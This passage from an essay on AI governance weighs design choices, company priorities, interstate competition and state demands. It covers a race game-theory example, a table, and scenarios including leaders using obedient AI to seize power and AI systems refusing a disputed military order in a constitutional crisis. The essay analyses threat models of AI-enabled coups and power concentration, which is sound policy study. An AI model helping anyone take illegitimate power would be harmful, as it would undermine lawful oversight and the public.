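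The kind of enforcement required depends on what the rivals want. Carlsmith imagines two countries that could build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, the chance of extinction is 50 percent. If the other country does, it is 60 percent, and if both go slowly, it is 10 percent. Suppose you value a world led by your own country at 1, extinction at 0, a world led by your rival at v, and the result of both going slowly halfway between the two national victories. If your rival goes slowly, then:

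- Rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- Going slowly is worth 0.9 × (1 + v) / 2.

If your rival is waiting, going slowly is better whenever v is above 1/9, meaning you think a world led by your rival would be more than a ninth as good as one led by your own country. If your rival rushes, going slowly is worth only 0.4v, so you rush too. This is a *stag hunt*, in which each side cooperates if it expects the other to. Inspectors who can confirm that the other side is waiting may be enough to sustain an agreement. If v is below 1/9, each country would break the agreement even with perfect information, and only penalties could prevent that.

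Leaders who don't believe in the danger would not see these payoffs and might rush anyway. Carlsmith is more hopeful about rules within a country than rules between countries, because a country already has a government to enforce them. The narrow supply chain for advanced chips gives governments some leverage, but a body strong enough to restrain every country could become a dangerous concentration of power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing might make sense against an opponent certain to race, but they point out that a country can influence whether its opponent races.

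A state that fears a rival may insist on obedient military systems and fast progress, and few companies can refuse it for long. Rivalry between states then outweighs both company priorities and developers' own design preferences. A state with a secure lead is under less pressure, as Japan was when the sea protected it, and can accept limits on its own systems. Design choices also matter more if governments want proof that an AI follows agreed rules, because someone has to build a system that outsiders can check.

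The table shows the circumstances in which each factor gains weight:

| Condition | Design choices | Company priorities | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of alignment | Easy | Intermediate | Very hard, because everyone must hold back |
| Leader's margin | Long | Long | Short |
| Cost of the safe option | Low | Moderate | High |
| Customers can see the difference | No | No | Yes |
| Frequency of the situation | Rare | Rare, because tests earn nothing | Common |
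| Common rule | Enforceable, for outcomes it leaves open | Unenforceable, if a leader has room to act alone | Unenforceable |
| State demands | Weak, or open to negotiation | Weak | Strong |

The conditions can favor different factors, and the table doesn't show how to combine them. Some conditions can also make others irrelevant. For example, a long lead over competitors hardly helps a company if its government orders it to hurry.

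### A close race with costly safety

Suppose one company is a month ahead of its rival, the only known way to keep its systems safe would slow its research by 30 percent, and no rule requires both companies to use that method. If it adopts the method and its rival does not, its lead disappears after a little over three months. A more cautious chief executive could accept that, but the rival would then determine how fast the field moves. Competition dominates in this case, and the most useful decision the company's leaders can make may be to help establish a rule that covers both companies.

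Design matters here mainly by changing how much safety measures slow a developer down. If engineers could get the same safety with a 3 percent slowdown, the lead would last 33 months, longer than the dangerous period in Gan's baseline. Improving the systems' manners would not have a comparable effect. If alignment is very hard, there may be no method that achieves this safety, however large the slowdown, which would leave only the common rule.

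### One company far ahead

If the leading company instead had an 18-month lead, it would stay ahead for five years with the same 30 percent slowdown, so it could no longer plausibly cite competition as a reason for refusing the safe option. Its leaders' priorities would then dominate. Their judgement would matter as much as their intentions, because a leader who overestimates the company's safety range will exceed it even without pressure from rivals.

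Dafoe says that the character and ideas of key individuals matter a lot at pivotal moments in history, and gives this as a reason for joining Google DeepMind to advise its leaders. This is compatible with his theory that competition determines the course of technology, because a long lead eases competitive pressure enough for individuals to make a difference.

If alignment turns out to be easy, such a company's leaders could use obedient AI to take power for themselves. An AI that refused to help would be one of the few remaining obstacles. But the same leaders decide how to train it, so its design protects the public only if they bind themselves in advance or outsiders can check what they have built. A government is likely to take an interest long before the 18 months are up, and its demands could then matter more than the company's priorities.

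### A constitutional crisis

During the constitutional crisis that MacAskill and Davidson describe, design would dominate because the AI systems' training would largely determine whether they carried out a disputed order. The market couldn't respond within hours, and the developers might be unable to change a model that the military runs on its own computers.

The variety of the systems matters, as well as the character of each. Suppose an order needs three systems, and each has a 50% chance of refusing. If they come from different developers and decide independently, the order goes through one time in eight. If all three run the same model and respond alike, as the GPT agents did on the crowded road, it goes through half the time. Variety makes a coup harder, but it also makes it harder to carry out a lawful order that some systems misjudge. Clear rules about who can settle the legal question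 would help with both problems.

Competition and state demands have their effect earlier, when the government decides which systems to buy. A defence ministry that bought every system from the most obedient supplier would have removed the possibility of refusal years before anyone gave the order.
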